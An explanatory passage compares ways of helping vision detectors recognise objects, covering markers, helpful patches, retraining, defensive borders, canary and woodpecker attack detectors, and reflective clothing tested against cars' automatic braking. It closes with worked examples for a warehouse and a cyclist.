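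A patch has the advantage of using features that the vision model already computes, so it can help a model that nobody has changed. A detector trained on ordinary photographs has no step that decodes the cells of an AprilTag, so the camera operator has to install marker software. Unlike a tag, though, a patch depends on the model, because it relies on that model's features.

A partly covered patch may also still give some of its benefit, whereas a strap over one corner of a tag may prevent the software from finding the complete outline it needs to read the tag.

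QR codes did much worse than Salman and colleagues' patches, but an AprilTag would probably have survived blur and noise much better than a QR code because its cells are larger. The smallest standard QR code is 29 cells wide including its margin, so each cell gets less than two pixels on a patch 50 pixels wide. An AprilTag is ten cells wide with its margin, which leaves five pixels per cell. The QR result therefore doesn't show that patches outperform markers in general.

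Some researchers have trained the marker and its reader together. In *Learnable Visual Markers* (2016), Grinchuk, Lebedev and Lempitsky used one network to turn a string of bits into a coloured pattern and another to recover the bits from a picture of it. They simulated the distortions of printing and photographing between the two networks and trained both by backpropagation. *DeepFormableTag* (2021) extended the approach to markers on bent surfaces, which would suit clothing better than a flat tag. As with helpful patches, gradients shape the pattern, but these markers still need their own reader.

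### Retraining the model

The model's owner can add foggy, frosty or blurred photographs to the training set and retrain the model. The new weights can then improve recognition on every camera that uses the model, without any printed patches.

The drawback of retraining is that the owner has to anticipate the conditions the model will face. Salman and colleagues cite earlier work in which training classifiers to cope with JPEG compression considerably reduced their accuracy on ordinary images. More varied training images can help even if they don't match any particular corruption. For example, Michaelis and colleagues made detectors more robust by adding training photographs that software had restyled to look like paintings.

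Training on patched images has similar limits, as *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) found with YOLOv10. The researchers first optimised an adversarial patch to hide people from the detector. They then retrained the detector on COCO photographs in which each person had a 25% chance of carrying the patch, optimised a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated the cycle up to five times.

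Average precision on people in clean images stayed at 58 or 59% after retraining. Retraining also protected the detector against the first patch, but not fully against new ones. In the simplest version of the experiment, new patches lowered average precision by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares did. Training on all the earlier patches instead of only the latest one worked better, although performance against newer patches still recovered only partly.

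The grey squares also provide a control that Si and colleagues' tests of angelic patches lacked. Bayer and colleagues gave the squares the same relative size and central position as an angelic patch. With squares on about half the people, and some at random positions elsewhere, the original detector's average precision fell from 59 to 52%. A plain square would therefore probably not have produced Si and colleagues' gains, though Si and colleagues used older detectors and frosted images.

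Bayer and colleagues also warn against putting patches on too many people during training, because the detector may then treat the patch as an essential part of a person and produce more false detections. The same could happen if a carmaker trained its detector to recognise a helpful patch. To prevent this, the carmaker would need to include training images of people without the patch, as well as images where the patch appears with no person present.

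A patch can still help after retraining, since Wang and colleagues' frames raised accuracy even after adversarial training. An owner who can do both should retrain first and then measure what the patch adds, because some of the gain measured on the old model may come from correcting errors that retraining would also fix.

### Patterns added after the picture is taken

A camera operator can also have software add a pattern to each image before the model processes it. This needs no printing, and the pattern never fades or turns away from the camera. But the right pattern depends on what the object is. A ship's owner can attach the "ship" pattern in advance, while the software would have to select a pattern before the model has classified the image. If the software used a first classification to select the pattern, it would reinforce that classification even when it was wrong.

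In the four-pixel example, the software would have to add the same white and black pixels to every image. This has the same effect as changing the classifier's offset from −0.2 to 0.5, so the classifier would again accept the blank object and the object of another class. With a linear classifier, a fixed pattern can only move the threshold, but with a neural network it may also change how the network responds to the rest of the image.

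#### A border that counteracts adversarial patches

In *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022) put the same fixed border around every image. Wang and colleagues' printed frame instead surrounds an object and differs for each class.

They made the border by alternating between attack and defence. The algorithm first adjusts an adversarial patch to lower the detector's scores for people, then adjusts the border to undo the damage by minimising

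$$\lVert f(F(P(x,t),s)) - f(x) \rVert.$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $x$ a photograph, $t$ the adversarial patch and $s$ the border. $P$ pastes the patch onto each person and $F$ adds the border. The loss is low when the detector's output on the attacked, bordered image matches its output on the original. The border is therefore trained to restore whatever the detector would have reported without the attack, including its mistakes, and the photographs don't need labels.

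On the INRIA collection of photographs of people, YOLOv2's average precision was 89.63% without an attack. Thys and colleagues' adversarial patch cut it to 18.80%, and the border raised it to 51.96%. On unattacked images, the border lowered YOLOv2's average precision by only 0.71 points. The drop was somewhat larger, between 1.6 and 2.6 points, for four detectors designed specifically for people. Adding the border took about 5 milliseconds per image with YOLOv2 and 13 with Faster R-CNN.

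An attacker can also design patches to work against the border. When Yu and colleagues optimised new patches on images that already had the border, YOLOv2's average precision was 44.49%, lower than before but still well above the undefended result. Under the same kind of attack, Faster R-CNN reached 54.21% after retraining on patched images, 59.41% with the border alone and 63.51% with both.

A later test, reported in *Fight Fire with Fire*, was much less favourable. The researchers made 488 patches to attack YOLOv8 with full knowledge of the border, and 357 of them (73%) defeated the border. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later test used a different detector and counted successful attacks instead of measuring average precision.

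#### Random patterns that reveal an attack

The canary and woodpecker patches in *Fight Fire with Fire* are harder for an attacker to plan for because the software can vary them. It first runs the detector normally and looks for weak boxes, which for YOLOv2 are those that score at least 0.05 but less than the 0.5 needed to count as a detection. An adversarial patch usually leaves weak boxes because it lowers a person's score without removing every sign of the person. The software then adds a small pattern near each weak box and runs the detector again.

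The canary is a picture of something unlikely in the scene, such as a zebra. The researchers optimised it so that the detector finds it in ordinary images but misses it near an adversarial patch. Its disappearance therefore signals an attack. The woodpecker starts as random noise, which the researchers optimised to make hidden people detectable again. The software adds the woodpecker to the image and reports an attack if the detector then finds another person. In one example, blank, black, grey and noisy squares in the same position all failed to make the person detectable again.

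The researchers tested both methods on four kinds of attack and five detectors. The F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the alarms and equals 1 when both are perfect, was 0.948 for the canary, 0.885 for the woodpecker and 0.964 for the two together. Each image took about a tenth of a second.

The combination raised a false alarm on 5.5% of unattacked images. If a camera processed ten images a second and the errors were spread evenly, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. An operator would probably want several alarms close together before responding.

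To test random placement, the researchers again made patches with full knowledge of the defence:

| Defence | Patches that defeated it, out of 488 |
|---|---|
| One canary in a fixed position | 338 |
| One of three canaries, on the left or right at random | 0 |
| One woodpecker in a fixed position | 228 |
| A woodpecker on the left or right at random | 0 |

The zeros probably mean that no patch could beat every possible placement. An attacker who prepares only for the left-hand woodpecker should still succeed whenever the software picks the left, which is half the time. But if the software picks again for each image, that attacker's patch would succeed on four images in a row only one time in 16. Random placement is therefore more useful on video than on a single photograph, but a printed helpful patch can't change from one image to the next.

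These patterns address attacks rather than bad weather. The software pastes a canary into the finished image, so fog on the road doesn't make the canary harder to see. A woodpecker might still help in fog, because a faint pedestrian could also leave a weak box that the woodpecker strengthens into a detection. The software would then find a real person but wrongly report an attack. The researchers didn't test this use, and it could just as well make the model detect people who aren't there.

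#### Learned visual prompts

A visual prompt is a pattern, often a border, that engineers optimise to adapt a fixed model to a new task. In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) tested whether prompts could protect a classifier against small adversarial changes. A single prompt for all images worked poorly, so they trained one for each class. They optimised these prompts jointly so that the software could compare the results without knowing the correct label. This roughly doubled the single prompt's accuracy under attack, but the classifier has to process each image several times.

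### How detectors respond to reflective clothing

Ordinary reflective clothing is designed to help human drivers and needs no gradients. Its effect on automatic braking varies from car to car. Kidd and Spivey's track tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) included plain white clothes, a reflective jacket and the reflective strips that two of the three cars did not respond to. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average percentage by which those two cars, with their headlights dipped, slowed before reaching the mannequin.

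| Car and road lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, no lighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Mazda, no lighting | 30 | 38 | 53 | 0 |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31 | 33 | 58 | 0 |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84 | 32 | 62 | 0 |

Each figure averages at most six trials, so small differences mean little, but the best clothing clearly depended on the car. White clothes worked best with the Honda under street lighting, while the jacket worked best with the Mazda on an unlit or dimly lit road. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips on black clothes may have looked like separate segments instead of a complete human shape.

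Switching to full beam also helped, and the car can do this without the pedestrian doing anything. With the mannequin in black on an unlit road, full beam raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0 to 40% and the Mazda's from 30 to 68%.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested a fuller outfit, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers wear. Four cars each made five night-time runs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin in ordinary clothes and five towards one in the outfit.

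| Car | Collisions avoided, ordinary clothes | Collisions avoided, high-visibility outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The total hardly changed, but the Honda neither warned nor braked in any run with the outfit. Five runs are too few to establish the difference for a single car, because even if the outfit had no effect, all three of the Honda's warnings would fall among the ordinary-clothes runs about one time in 12. The result is more convincing alongside Kidd and Spivey's, because their Honda, a different model, also never slowed for reflective clothing. In daylight, AAA found no harm from the outfit in any of the four cars.

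### A warehouse that owns its robots and boxes

Suppose a company has 20,000 boxes and 50 robots that must find and pick up a particular box. The company controls the boxes, cameras and models, so every option in the first table except reflective clothing is practical.

AprilTags are the natural option to try first because the robot needs to identify individual boxes. Si and colleagues use the same pattern for every object in a category, so a "box" patch could help the robot find boxes but couldn't distinguish box 4,812 from box 4,813. The 36h11 family of tags has too few codes for 20,000 boxes, but larger families exist. The robot can also use a tag to work out the box's distance and angle, which it needs for gripping.

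A tag 10 cm wide, including its margin, has cells 1 cm wide. With the camera from the earlier distance example, each cell covers about three pixels at 3 m, which should be enough in a well-lit aisle. Printing tags on several sides would help when a box has turned round.

Some boxes will still have torn or hidden tags. The company could retrain its detector on photographs of its own boxes, including dusty and badly lit ones, and update 50 robots by sending them a file. To use optimised patches, it would have to relabel 20,000 boxes, and perhaps relabel them again after a major change to the model. Patches become more attractive if the company is printing new boxes anyway, or if the retrained detector still makes many errors in steam or freezing fog.

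The company can settle this with a trial. It would photograph the same boxes with plain sides, with tags and with patches, then run the retrained detector on all three sets and the tag reader on the tagged boxes. The trial should also include patches on empty shelves, since the detector might report a box that isn't there and the robot would waste time reaching for it. If the detector finds many patched boxes that the other two methods miss, the patch is worth printing. The patch only needs to work with the company's own model.

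Software borders and canaries would add little unless somebody had a reason to attack the robots. They might be more useful in a warehouse open to the public.

### A cyclist facing unknown cars

A cyclist riding home in the dark can't retrain a carmaker's detector or add a border to its images. An AprilTag on the cyclist's back won't help unless the car has software that reads it and treats it as a sign of a person. The remaining choices are lights, clothing and a helpful patch.

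Most cars still have human drivers, and reflective clothing helps drivers notice people at night, so it can reduce collisions even if it makes automatic braking less effective. Suppose a cyclist crosses a car's path 1,000 times. In dark clothes, the driver fails to notice the cyclist 100 times, and automatic braking prevents half of the resulting collisions, leaving 50. In reflective clothes, the driver fails to notice the cyclist 40 times, and braking prevents only a fifth of the collisions, leaving 32. Even if braking prevented none of them, there would be 40 collisions, still fewer than the 50 in dark clothes.

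The answer could change for a driverless car. If the car relied only on the same braking system, the dark clothes would lead to 500 collisions and the reflective ones to 800. These numbers are invented, and neither AAA nor Kidd and Spivey tested cyclists, but the calculation shows why one outfit may not be best for both kinds of car.

An optimised patch is harder to recommend than reflective clothing. Si and colleagues' evidence that their patches help detectors not used to design them comes only from digital tests. They also didn't test the patches at night, when a dark pattern may reflect too little light for the camera to record. Glare from nearby reflective material could also hide the pattern. A cyclist who wanted to try a patch could put it on a bag or jacket without covering lights or reflectors, but couldn't know whether it would help the next car detect them.

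Carmakers could remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing on one pattern and including it in their training images. The cyclist would then no longer depend on transfer, although Bayer and colleagues' warning about false detections would apply. A simpler step, which would help people in any clothes, is for organisations that test automatic braking to vary the mannequin's clothing. Kidd and Spivey recommend this because testing the same standard mannequin every time may encourage developers to design for it too narrowly.
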